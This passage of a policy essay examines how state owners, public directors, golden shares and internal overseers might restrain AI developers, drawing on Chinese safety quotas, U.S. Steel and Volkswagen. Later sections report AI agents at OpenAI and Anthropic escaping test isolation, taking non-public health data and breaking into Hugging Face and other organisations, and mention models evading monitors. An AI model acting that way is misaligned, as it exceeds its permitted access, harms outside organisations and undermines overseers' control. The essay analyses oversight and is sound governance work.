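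Singapore created this check to stop a reckless government from spending the country's savings. It doesn't cover the heads of most companies in which Temasek invests, and it doesn't set a safety goal. A veto over appointments also can't guarantee that a company's head will be distant from politicians, as Ho Ching, the wife of the then prime minister, led Temasek from 2004 to 2021. The design could still suit a state-owned AI developer, because the government would have to persuade someone with an independent mandate before installing a loyalist or removing a cautious chief executive.

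### When careers depended on accident deaths

China's "death ceilings" are the best evidence that a state can improve safety by tying officials' promotions to it. The central government introduced them in 2004 after years of increasingly severe accidents in coal mines, chemical plants and other workplaces, according to the American Economic Association's *Staying beneath the death ceiling* (2017). It set each province a maximum number of deaths for each of several kinds of accident, and made promotion harder for officials in provinces that exceeded a ceiling.

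China's official count of deaths from all kinds of accidents, most of them on the roads, then fell from about 137,000 in 2004 to about 72,000 in 2012. But other things were changing too. For example, the government closed thousands of small mines, and better roads and hospitals would have saved lives even if officials' incentives had stayed the same.

Fisman and Wang (2017), in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, examined whether officials reported deaths honestly. They compared the number of deaths that each province reported in each category with its ceiling. Accurate counts should have varied smoothly around the ceiling, because even careful officials can't control accidents precisely enough to stop just below it.

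In a province where both the ceiling and the expected number of deaths are 100, and deaths are independent, chance alone would put the total between 95 and 100 in about 23% of years and between 101 and 106 in about 22%. Over many provinces and years, the two ranges should contain almost the same number of results. Fisman and Wang instead found a sharp drop at the ceiling in every category, with many provinces reporting totals just below it and very few just above.

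Some of this pattern could be real. Officials who were close to the limit in November might have sent out more inspectors or closed a dangerous mine until January. But such a precise pattern in every category strongly suggests manipulation. An official can leave a death out, put it in another category or record it in the following year.

Fisman and Wang also compared provinces and found that reported deaths fell more in those that tied city officials' careers to safety. They suggest that incentives work better when officials at several levels share them. City officials are closer to the mines and factories, so they can do more to prevent accidents, but they can also falsify records more easily. The larger fall in reported deaths could therefore partly reflect more false reporting, although it would be surprising if false reporting explained all of it.

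The multitask model in the previous section describes this problem, but here the people whose careers depended on the measure also helped to produce it. The problem would probably be worse in AI, because a death usually leaves a body and a grieving family, while an AI system's attempt to evade its monitors may leave only a log file that a few employees understand. A state that wanted to promote AI executives for having few incidents would need someone else to count the incidents.

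### Does a state owner want safety?

A government has reasons to count harm that shareholders ignore, since it pays for hospitals and disaster relief and may lose power after a catastrophe. But it also has goals of its own that can conflict with safety, so a state-owned company may not be safer than a private one, even if it has no need to maximise profit.

*The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (Fisman and Wang, 2015) compared Chinese companies that had a former senior official among their top executives with companies that did not. Workers at the connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers at the others. The connected companies had few recorded safety violations in years without a fatal accident. After fatal accidents, their share prices fell and well-connected executives tended to leave. Fisman and Wang infer that connections helped companies avoid expensive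 safety measures before accidents more than they protected companies or executives afterwards.

Connected companies are not the same as state-owned ones, and dangerous businesses may have more reason to recruit former officials. But a similar pattern appeared within individual companies over time. The difference was smaller in provinces where safety regulators' promotions depended on meeting targets. This suggests the death ceilings may have made regulators more willing to confront powerful companies, even though the ceilings also encouraged false reporting.

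A state can put speed ahead of safety. In July 2011, two high-speed trains collided near Wenzhou, China, killing 40 people. The railway ministry ran and regulated the trains, and it had been building the network extremely fast. Official investigators blamed badly designed signalling equipment and poor safety management. The government punished dozens of officials and in 2013 broke up the ministry, separating the operator from the regulator.

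Democracies have made similar mistakes, particularly in secret military work. The US Department of Energy owned Rocky Flats, a Colorado factory that made plutonium parts for nuclear weapons, and was largely responsible for supervising its safety. In 1989 federal agents raided the site to investigate environmental crimes. Rockwell, the contractor that ran it, later pleaded guilty and paid an $18.5 million fine. Secrecy had made it hard for the public to learn about the dangers, and the department's need for weapons had given it a reason to keep the factory open.

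A state-owned company can be unsafe even when the state wants it to be safe. In 2004, gas escaped from a well beneath Statoil's (now Equinor's) Snorre A platform. An explosion could have killed many people, but the crew regained control and nobody was hurt. Norway's safety regulator found serious failings throughout the organisation. Norway had good rules for choosing the company's board, but it relied on the separate regulator to discover what had gone wrong and demand changes.

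A government's goals could change the result of the hypothetical release decision. Waiting costs $3 billion and saves society an expected $10 billion, so a government that counted everyone's losses would wait. If half of the $900 billion in damage outside the company would fall on other countries and the government ignored that half, the expected saving would drop to $5.5 billion, and it would still wait. But if it also believed that losing its lead over a rival power would cost it $4 billion, waiting would cost $7 billion in total, and it would release the model.

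### Who runs state-controlled AI companies?

Humain is the clearest example of a company that a government created to develop AI. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund (PIF), launched it in May 2025. It builds data centres and develops an Arabic language model, ALLaM. It does not train the world's most capable models, but companies that do may depend on its computing power. In Zawya's *HUMAIN CEO says AI success depends on execution*, chief executive Tareq Amin says Elon Musk's xAI is among the companies placing or committing work to data centres in Saudi Arabia.

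Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman is Saudi Arabia's prime minister and the chairman of both PIF and Humain. In the OECD's terms, he leads the government that sets the goals, the owner that appoints the board, and the board that supervises the chief executive. Saudi Arabia is not an OECD member, and its arrangement is nearly the opposite of the arm's-length model. It lets the crown prince stop a dangerous project quickly, but if he favours the project, nobody else inside the structure can stop it.

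The oil company Aramco has since bought 49% of Humain, leaving PIF with 51% when the sale closed in November 2026, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain*. The change adds little independence, because the Saudi state also controls Aramco. A stock market listing could add more. Humain was preparing for one in September, with no definite date, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Private shareholders would probably ask for more information, but they would also expect a return.

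Humain's launch announcement, *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (OMalia, 2025), which was sent out on the fund's behalf, promised technology, investment, talent and a leading position for Saudi Arabia, but did not include safety among its aims. PIF says its strategy for 2026 to 2030 focuses on financial returns, efficient investment and a larger role for the private sector (PIF, 2026). Humain sells software that checks the quality of AI systems and monitors them for risks (HUMAIN, 2026). Selling these tools is useful, but it does not commit Humain's own leaders to delay anything.

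China Telecom talks more about safety. In March 2026 its president, Liu Guiqing, made five proposals to the telecom industry, including one to improve the governance of AI security. The company has also built a security framework for its models and released a publicly available "guardrail" for large models, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *MWC 2026* (2026). The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so such promises may cover hacking, forbidden political content and dangerous behaviour by the model itself, and a leader could do well on the first two while neglecting the third.

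The party chooses China Telecom's top leaders, who supervise its AI units, so the party can directly make AI safety count in their careers. But these leaders also have to deliver revenue, computing capacity and the government's technology plans, and Liu described a strategy of turning a telecom operator into a technology company. The United States has long accused the three operators of links to China's military and barred Americans from investing in them, which forced China Mobile off the New York Stock Exchange in 2021. The accusation comes from a rival government and doesn't establish what the operators' AI is for, but if the military did use it, outsiders would be unlikely to hear about the AI's failures.

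The party will also appoint the leaders of the new National Data Group, whose main business is developing data resources. Its owners include the State Council, all three telecom operators and two electricity grid companies. China's best-known AI models come from other companies, mostly private ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, where the party cannot simply rotate the chief executive. The state also holds small stakes in some Chinese internet companies, but these work differently.

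A company with strong ties to a government can still publish a safety policy. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, wrote its Frontier AI Safety Framework with two outside organisations, SaferAI and METR. According to the Emirati newspaper Aletihad, G42 promised internal audits, annual external reviews and a public transparency report. It also created a governance board to oversee safety rules and incidents. The four members the newspaper named are G42's own lawyers and risk managers, so they may have to restrain the executives they work for.

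Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 under an agreement that included security assurances to the American and Emirati governments. G42 also needs American chips, and it may have adopted its safety framework partly to satisfy those partners. If so, a state-controlled developer's suppliers and foreign investors could influence its safety rules more than its formal process for choosing leaders does.

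## What do government seats and special shares achieve in private companies?

A government can also have a say in a company owned mainly by private investors. It can appoint a public director, a board member who represents the public interest. It can hold a golden share, which carries a veto or an appointment right out of proportion to its economic value. Or it can own some of the stock. American public directors have a poor record of preventing scandals, partly because shareholders' directors always outnumbered them. Vetoes are stronger, but the best-known recent one, the US president's veto at U.S. Steel, protects plants and jobs rather than safety.

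### A seat, a veto and a stake

| | What the government can learn | What it can block | What it can start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board seat | Whatever managers tell the board, though the director may have to keep it secret | Nothing without other directors' votes | It can propose things to the board |
| Veto | Whatever the company must disclose when it asks for consent | The decisions on an agreed list | Nothing |
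| Passive stake | What other shareholders learn | Nothing | Nothing |

In the hypothetical release decision, a government with three of the company's 15 board seats would need five more votes to stop the release. A government with a veto over releases could stop it alone, provided someone told it about the one-percentage-point risk. A government that owned a tenth of the stock and had promised to stay passive might not learn of the release until it was public.

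### Public directors in America

In the 1860s Congress gave the Union Pacific Railroad land and lent it government bonds to build part of the first railway across the continent. In return, the president appointed two of its directors and, after 1864, five of the 20. At least one government director had to sit on every committee. The government directors also had to inspect the line and report to the interior secretary.

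The railroad's insiders meanwhile owned a construction company, Crédit Mobilier, and had the railroad hire it at inflated prices. Oakes Ames, a congressman who had invested in both, sold Crédit Mobilier shares cheaply to other members of Congress. The New York Sun exposed the scheme in 1872, using letters from a lawsuit. The government directors had better access than most later government directors would have, but one of them, Congressman James Brooks, had obtained shares himself. The House censured him and Ames in 1873.

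The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) got its public directors through a political bargain. *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites* (Levin, 1965) describes the 1962 law that created Comsat as a compromise, because Congress refused either to give satellites entirely to the telephone companies or to have the government own them. Lee Loevinger, then a senior Justice Department lawyer, recalled in an interview published by COMSAT History that the Senate was near an impasse when he suggested that the president appoint some of the directors. He believed this did much to break the deadlock.

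The president appointed three of Comsat's 15 directors with the Senate's consent, according to the text of the law published by JAXA, Japan's space agency. Lyndon Johnson chose the heads of General Motors, the University of California and the main trade union federation, all of whom already had demanding jobs. Herman Schwartz, a law professor, noted in the Harvard Law Review in 1965 that the law gave the president's appointees no separate duties and no staff, so it was unclear what they should do that the other directors would not. Comsat had no scandal like Crédit Mobilier, but a federal regulator also supervised it, and there is little evidence that the three directors made a difference.

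The president also appointed five of the 18 directors of Fannie Mae, a shareholder-owned company that buys home loans from lenders. In 2006 its regulator found that managers had manipulated the accounts between 1998 and 2004, partly to earn bonuses, and that the board had failed to supervise them. The White House stopped filling the five seats in 2004, and Congress abolished them in July 2008, weeks before the government took control of the failing company. The seats were empty during the worst years of risky lending, so the collapse is weak evidence about public directors, but the accounting manipulation happened while they were in office.

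For decades, New Jersey's chief justice appointed six of the roughly two dozen directors of Prudential, an insurer then owned by its policyholders. State regulators concluded in 1996 that Prudential's agents had misled customers for more than a decade, for example by persuading them to use up the value of old policies to pay for new ones. Prudential eventually paid more than $2 billion in compensation.

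| Company | Public directors | Who appointed them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific, from 1864 | 5 of 20 | The president | Insiders overcharged the railroad, and a public director obtained some of their shares |
| Comsat, from 1964 | 3 of 15 | The president, with the Senate's consent | No comparable scandal |
| Fannie Mae, until 2004 | 5 of 18 | The president | Managers manipulated the accounts |
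| Prudential, until about 2001 | 6 of about 24 | New Jersey's chief justice | Agents misled customers for years |

These cases could make public directors look worse than they were, because a quiet objection that stops a bad plan, unlike a scandal, usually leaves no record. But there is no strong example of public directors succeeding.

### Why did they achieve so little?

Public directors held between a fifth and just over a quarter of the seats, so they could win a vote only by persuading directors the shareholders had chosen. They could still have raised the alarm if they had known what was happening. But they had no investigators of their own and relied on papers management had prepared, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee does now.

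A public director who finds a problem may also be unsure whom to tell. Directors normally have a fiduciary duty to keep the company's secrets. If a regulator's appointee learned at a board meeting that a model had evaded its monitors, telling the regulator could breach that duty. The Union Pacific law solved this problem by requiring its public directors to report to the government, but the case also shows that a clear duty to report is not enough if the directors are compromised or nobody acts on their reports.

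Politicians can also use the seats to reward allies. The president also appointed directors at Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's smaller competitor. The Chicago Tribune reported that one of them, former White House adviser Rahm Emanuel, earned at least $320,000 for about 14 months on the board and sat on none of its working committees. A judge appointed Prudential's directors, which should have reduced patronage, but the sales scandal still happened.

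### The president's veto at U.S. Steel

Golden shares date back to Margaret Thatcher's privatisations in Britain, as Noah (2026) explains in *How Steelworkers Might Shape the Midterm Elections*. Her government sold state companies but kept special shares in several of them, mainly to stop unwelcome takeovers.

In June 2025 Donald Trump made a golden share a condition of letting the Japanese company Nippon Steel buy U.S. Steel. Cravath's *Following De Novo CFIUS Review, U.S. Government Approves Nippon Steel’s Proposed Acquisition* (2025) lists the powers that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced. Without the consent of the president or a person he chooses, U.S. Steel cannot:

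- change its name, move its headquarters out of Pittsburgh or move its legal home abroad
- cut or delay $14 billion of planned investment
- move production or jobs out of the United States
- close or idle plants before certain dates, except for normal temporary stoppages for reasons such as safety

Other protections cover pay, pricing, foreign supplies and acquisitions. The government also appoints one of the three independent directors and approves the other two, according to press reports that Cravath cites. In earlier deals with foreign buyers, the government often approved directors whom the company nominated and held vetoes over a few security matters, but it did not usually appoint a director itself or hold a veto this broad.

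US Steel's charter gives the powers to Trump by name, requiring written consent from him or his representative while he is president, according to The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’*. Under later presidents, the powers pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to AP's *Trump gets ‘golden share’ power in US Steel buyout*. Nippon wanted them to expire after perhaps three or four years, but The Spokesman-Review reports that Lutnick and other officials insisted they last forever.

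In *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the company's board and gave an under secretary there the power to consent to decisions. Both keep these roles only while they work for the government, unless Trump decides otherwise. They have the official backing that Comsat's directors lacked, but little independence from the president.

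Accounts differ on whether Trump has used the veto. In September 2025 U.S. Steel dropped a plan to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that Lutnick had told the chief executive, David Burritt, that Trump would use his powers to block the plan. Burritt later denied that Trump had vetoed anything, according to CBS News' *CEO David Burritt says U.S. Steel "absolutely" still an American company*, but agreed that closing a plant would require approval. When a reporter asked Lutnick in June 2026 whether the government had used the share, he answered, "A little bit." In CBS News' *Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary, talks U.S. Steel and "golden share"*, he describes informal conversations in which officials encourage the company to grow rather than cut back.

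All three accounts could be true. A company that expects a veto will drop a plan before the government formally refuses it. The power is then effective, but there may be no written decision for a court or the public to examine. By September 2026 the share was complicating wage talks between U.S. Steel and its main union, according to Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026). Noah thinks the share has put Trump in a difficult position. Workers can reasonably blame a president for a decision he had the power to stop.

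None of the powers on Lutnick's list requires safe working conditions. In August 2025, less than two months after the sale closed, an explosion at U.S. Steel's coke plant in Clairton, Pennsylvania, killed two workers. The veto was not designed to prevent such accidents, and it could make a dangerous plant harder to close permanently.

### Volkswagen and the limits in Europe

European Union law restricts golden shares because they can discourage investors from other member states. The leading example is the European Court of Justice's 2007 ruling on a 1960 German law that protected Volkswagen in three ways. No shareholder could cast more than 20% of the votes, however many shares it owned. Major decisions needed more than 80% approval instead of the usual 75%, so an owner of 20% could block them. The federal government and the state of Lower Saxony could each appoint two members of the supervisory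 board, which oversees the company's managers, as long as they owned any shares.

Lower Saxony owned just over 20% of Volkswagen. Major decisions needed an 80% majority, so it could block them, which would have taken a stake of more than 25% in an ordinary German company. A cap on each shareholder's votes also meant that no other investor could outvote it by buying more shares. The European Court of Justice held that the voting cap combined with the 80% rule, and the government's board seats, gave public authorities more influence than their investment justified, which restricted the free movement of capital. Germany said it was protecting workers and small shareholders, but the court found that it had not shown why these rules were necessary.

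Germany then repealed the cap and the appointment right but kept the 80% rule, and the court accepted this in 2013. Lower Saxony still has two seats under Volkswagen's own articles of association. Its representatives were on the board while Volkswagen fitted millions of diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Researchers who tested the cars on the road, and then American regulators, uncovered the cheating in 2014 and 2015. Lower Saxony also depends on Volkswagen for jobs and tax revenue, so its interests differ from those of people who breathe the exhaust.

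The court does allow narrow vetoes. In 2002 it upheld Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies. A minister could oppose only certain decisions about strategic assets, such as pipelines. The minister had to act within strict deadlines and give reasons, and could be challenged in court. On the same day, the court struck down French powers over the oil company Elf Aquitaine because they had no precise criteria. A veto over AI releases would be more likely to be upheld in Europe if it followed the Belgian model.

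### One per cent in China, ten per cent of Intel

Chinese state investors have bought stakes of about 1%, often called special management shares, in units of several internet companies. In 2021 a state-backed investor bought 1% of a Beijing unit of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and appointed one of the unit's three directors. The unit holds important licences for ByteDance's Chinese services. Weibo, a social media company, has told American investors that a state-backed investor owns 1% of one of its units and can appoint a director and veto certain decisions about content and future fundraising.

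An ordinary 1% shareholder could not elect anyone, so the power comes from the agreement that accompanies the shares. That power applies inside the unit that does the regulated work, where a director may learn more than on the parent company's board. But the Chinese state can already punish these companies and withdraw their licences, so it is hard to tell how much the shares add. Their main known use is to control information, and they provide little evidence about safety. American politicians dislike the arrangement. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* mentions a proposal to ban companies with a Chinese golden share from American stock exchanges, and calls it "pretty wild" that the United States has created a golden share of its own.

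The US government's stake in the chipmaker Intel is about ten times as large in percentage terms but carries much less formal power. In August 2025 the government bought 9.9% for $8.9 billion, using money it had already set aside for Intel's factories. It became the largest shareholder but took no board seat, and it agreed to vote with the board on most matters. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* adds that the government can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip-making business. This option discourages Intel from selling control of the business but does not forbid it.

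The government has made a large profit. Its stake was worth as much as $61 billion before falling to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. An analyst quoted in the article complains that Washington has many dealmakers but "no chief investment officer". Nobody seems to have the job of using these shares for a public purpose other than profit or supply.

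A government doesn't need shares to influence who leads a company. Trump had called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign days before the deal, but Tan kept his job. The government owned no part of the chipmaker Nvidia, but Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reports that the company reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026, less than two weeks after dismissing him, allegedly after intense lobbying by the White House.

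### Who wants public stakes in AI developers?

The most far-reaching proposal is Senator Bernie Sanders' *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, which would require the largest AI companies to give half their stock to a public fund. According to the bill's summary, the president would nominate seven commissioners, including an AI safety expert, from a list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, says the commission would use its votes to block decisions that hurt Americans.

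*An End to AI Competition?*, a critical paper from the American Action Forum, explains how the fund would get its shares. A company with 100 shares of any class would issue 100 new shares of that class to the fund. At SpaceX, this would cut Elon Musk's share of the votes from about 82% to 41%, and the fund would need hardly any support from other shareholders to outvote him. At Anthropic, the rule, read literally, would create a second Class T share, so the Trust would have to share its power over directors with the fund.

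Sanders's bill tries to fix the old problem of unclear duties. The fund's representatives on each board would have to advance the commission's goals even at the shareholders' expense, and shareholders could not sue them for it. But the commission has five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill's summary does not rank them, so it is unclear how representatives should vote on a delay that would make the public safer but cost workers their jobs.

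The fund would also pay a 5% annual dividend, which on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,000 for each American. Voters who relied on that money might not welcome a costly delay.

American Action Forum argues that political directors would intimidate the others and that companies could use their connections to the government to keep out competitors. It also warns that one owner with seats throughout the industry could lead competitors to coordinate, the same risk as at China's state telecom operators. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate how the companies compete, which might also stop the commission from slowing a race to release unsafe models. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* says the bill has virtually no chance of passing, and notes that Norway's wealth fund, which Sanders admires, caps its stake in any listed company at 10%.

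OpenAI has suggested a much milder plan. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI if other leading developers did the same. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* says the shares could go into a fund like Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth, and that Congress would have to approve. Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*, says that, unlike Sanders's plan, OpenAI's would not require it to give up board seats.

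Supporters of a government stake mostly want to share the profits. Joseph Blasi, who teaches corporate governance at Rutgers University, argues in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* that the public should benefit because AI relies on public data, research and infrastructure. This may justify a dividend, but a stake without votes or board seats would not help anyone stop a release.

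It could even make the government less willing to stop one. Tad DeHaven of the free-market Cato Institute objects in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* that a referee should not have a stake in the teams. In the hypothetical case, a 5% owner would lose only $100 million by waiting, far less than the public would gain. The larger danger is that officials come to treat a rising share price as their own success.

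The US government has already delayed AI releases without owning any shares in the companies. Engadget reports that the administration ordered Anthropic to block access to two models and asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the administration had approved. Trump told TIME that he "might" take government stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic had reportedly held no talks about a government stake by July.

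### A golden share for safety alone

A government could instead ask for a single share that pays no dividend but lets it veto a short list of dangerous decisions. The table shows one possible version.

| Decision that needs consent | What the holder would have to see |
|---|---|
| Releasing a model that reaches a severe risk level in the company's safety framework | All safety test results, including failures, and the model itself |
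| Giving such a model tools or internet access inside the company | The monitoring plan and reports of earlier incidents |
| Resuming work after a serious incident | The investigation and the changes made since |
| Sending the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, to another organisation | The recipient's security arrangements |
| Weakening the safety framework | The proposed text and any objections from safety staff |

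The list would exclude prices, hiring, office locations and a model's political opinions. The second and third rows matter because a veto limited to releases would not have covered the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing.

The president should not hold the special share personally, as he does at U.S. Steel. A small commission with fixed, staggered terms would be harder for one politician to control, although the US Constitution may limit how well Congress can protect commissioners from dismissal. Prudential's experience suggests that a respectable method of appointment isn't enough, so the commission would also need engineers who can run their own tests and the right to question the company's safety staff without their managers present.

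The procedure could draw on Belgium's rules. The company would notify the commission 30 days before a release, the same period as in Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary government reviews. The commission would have to object in writing within those 30 days, and the company could appeal to a court. For most listed decisions, the company could go ahead if the commission did not respond. For the highest level of risk, it would have to wait for explicit approval, since an overworked commission might otherwise approve a dangerous model by missing a deadline.

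Enforcement would also need to differ from U.S. Steel's. The Deep Dive reports that any action the steelmaker takes without the required consent is legally void. A court can undo a name change or a merger, but it cannot recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. The commission would need the power to seek an emergency court order before the release, and executives who released the model anyway would have to face penalties.

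A commission that counted everyone's losses would delay the hypothetical release. It could also be too cautious, because the public would blame it for an accident but might never notice the benefits lost when it blocked a model. Having to publish its reasons and defend them in court would only partly correct this.

If the commission held the same share in every major developer, it would have an advantage over Anthropic's Trust or OpenAI's committee because it could delay competing companies together. In the earlier example with a rival, delaying one company avoided only $2 billion of expected harm and cost $3 billion. If delaying both companies avoided the full $10 billion of expected harm and cost $3 billion each, society would gain $4 billion, even though neither delay was worthwhile alone. Foreign developers would remain outside the arrangement.

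If Congress were willing to impose such a veto on the whole industry, it could achieve much the same thing with a licensing law instead. A golden share is more useful where no such law exists and a government has something that one company wants, such as approval for a merger. But Trump obtained his powers over U.S. Steel in this way, and a government that bargains company by company may ask for things unrelated to safety.

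## What keeps overseers inside a private company from using their powers?

Anthropic's trustees can replace directors, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, but there is little public evidence that either body has overruled management on safety. Overseers like these get most of their information from managers, and they often owe their posts to the people they oversee. Outside evaluators, who began working inside Anthropic in October 2026 and signed agreements with OpenAI in November, could give them better information. Competition is harder to deal with, because even an independent and well-informed overseer may decide that delaying a release would achieve nothing if competitors went ahead.

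### What reaches the board

At OpenAI, management decides whether a model is safe enough to release, and the SSC can then intervene. Anthropic followed a similar order under the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks. The chief executive and another executive, the responsible scaling officer, decided whether a model's safeguards were good enough, then shared their decision and the evidence for it with the board and the trustees. At both companies, managers reach a conclusion before the overseers see the evidence, and the managers' staff prepare most of that evidence.

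Managers can mislead a board without lying, for example by leaving out an incident that looked minor. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Board ‘Not Aware Of ChatGPT Launch’* reports a more serious accusation from Helen Toner, that Sam Altman gave OpenAI's old board inaccurate information. She said this made it "basically impossible" to know how well the safety processes worked. Altman denies trying to deceive the board.

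### When did the overseers learn of the 2026 break-ins?

OpenAI itself found out late about some of the incidents in which its agents broke into outside systems. The dates in the table come from Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), and Mint's *After rogue AI hack, Hugging Face CEO asks OpenAI for ‘radical transparency’*.

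| What OpenAI's models did | When OpenAI knew | When outsiders knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the internet from a closed test, by 26 May | An internal team noticed at about that time | August |
| Took non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's health insurance system, on 18 June | August | OpenAI told the government on 10 September |
| Broke into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Several days later | Hugging Face detected the attack itself |

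These dates are for OpenAI's staff and managers. The SSC knew about the Hugging Face attack no later than 27 July, when *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* (Shah, 2026) quoted a company spokesperson who said the committee was overseeing the review. That was two months after the internal team first saw models reach the internet. Anthropic announced on 30 July that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic's trustees must have known by then, and may have known much earlier.

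A lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November could establish more. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he alleges the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that he counts the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. No court has ruled on these claims, but if the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents and question directors under oath.

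Better reporting to the board would not have revealed the Medicare breach in June, because nobody at OpenAI had noticed it. Someone would have had to search the test logs. In other cases, staff noticed a problem but managers didn't act on it. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives months before the attack to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time. If the warning had also gone to the SSC, the committee could have asked about monitoring before anything went wrong.

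### An auditor who reports to the board

In *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, proposes that AI developers create a team that continually assesses how the company manages risk. The team would report directly to the board and be independent of senior management.

Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) places the internal audit team in auditors' standard three-lines scheme. The first line is the people who build and run the product and manage its risks from day to day. The second line is the risk and safety specialists who advise and challenge them. Both lines answer to management. Internal auditors, the third line, check whether the other two are doing their jobs and report their findings to the board.

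At OpenAI, auditors could have sampled the spring's test logs, checked whether the tests were as isolated as staff believed, and sent the results straight to the SSC. They would also have given the committee some staff of its own. For this to work, the board would have to choose the team's leader and set their pay, since a chief executive who controlled either could discourage the team from reporting bad news.

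Schuett concedes that internal audit slows a company down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on people who can recognise bad practices. AI developers would also need auditors who understand how models behave, and such people are scarce. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic listed, does not. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that researchers have paid more attention to outside testing than to internal audit.

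Schuett also suggests that auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, already requires large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic risks. The company must share these reports with its directors at least every quarter, but this requirement doesn't cover a director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. Anthropic's trustees are not directors, so the law doesn't entitle them to the reports.

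Employees will use such a channel only if they trust it, and OpenAI's disputed dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have damaged that trust.

### Outside evaluators with employees' access

On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argues that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. Under his three-step plan, each developer would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Altman promised the same for OpenAI, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

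Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom financial regulators station inside large banks. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine both its models' training and the finished products. Unlike bank supervisors, they have no legal power to make the company change anything.

Anthropic's evaluators come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI. The terms come from Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

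| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company computers and office space | Six people, for four months |
| Contact with staff | Staff can share information much as they would with a colleague | Apollo can talk to pre-approved staff. If others approach it, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
| Not available | Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
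| Publication | Anthropic has no veto. It can remove narrow categories of information, and METR can publicly dispute the removals | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

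Access to staff messages could matter a lot. If an evaluator had seen OpenAI's staff advise against stopping the hacking test in late June, they might have asked for a second opinion two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Apollo's terms would have made this less likely.

OpenAI's programme still covers important questions. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

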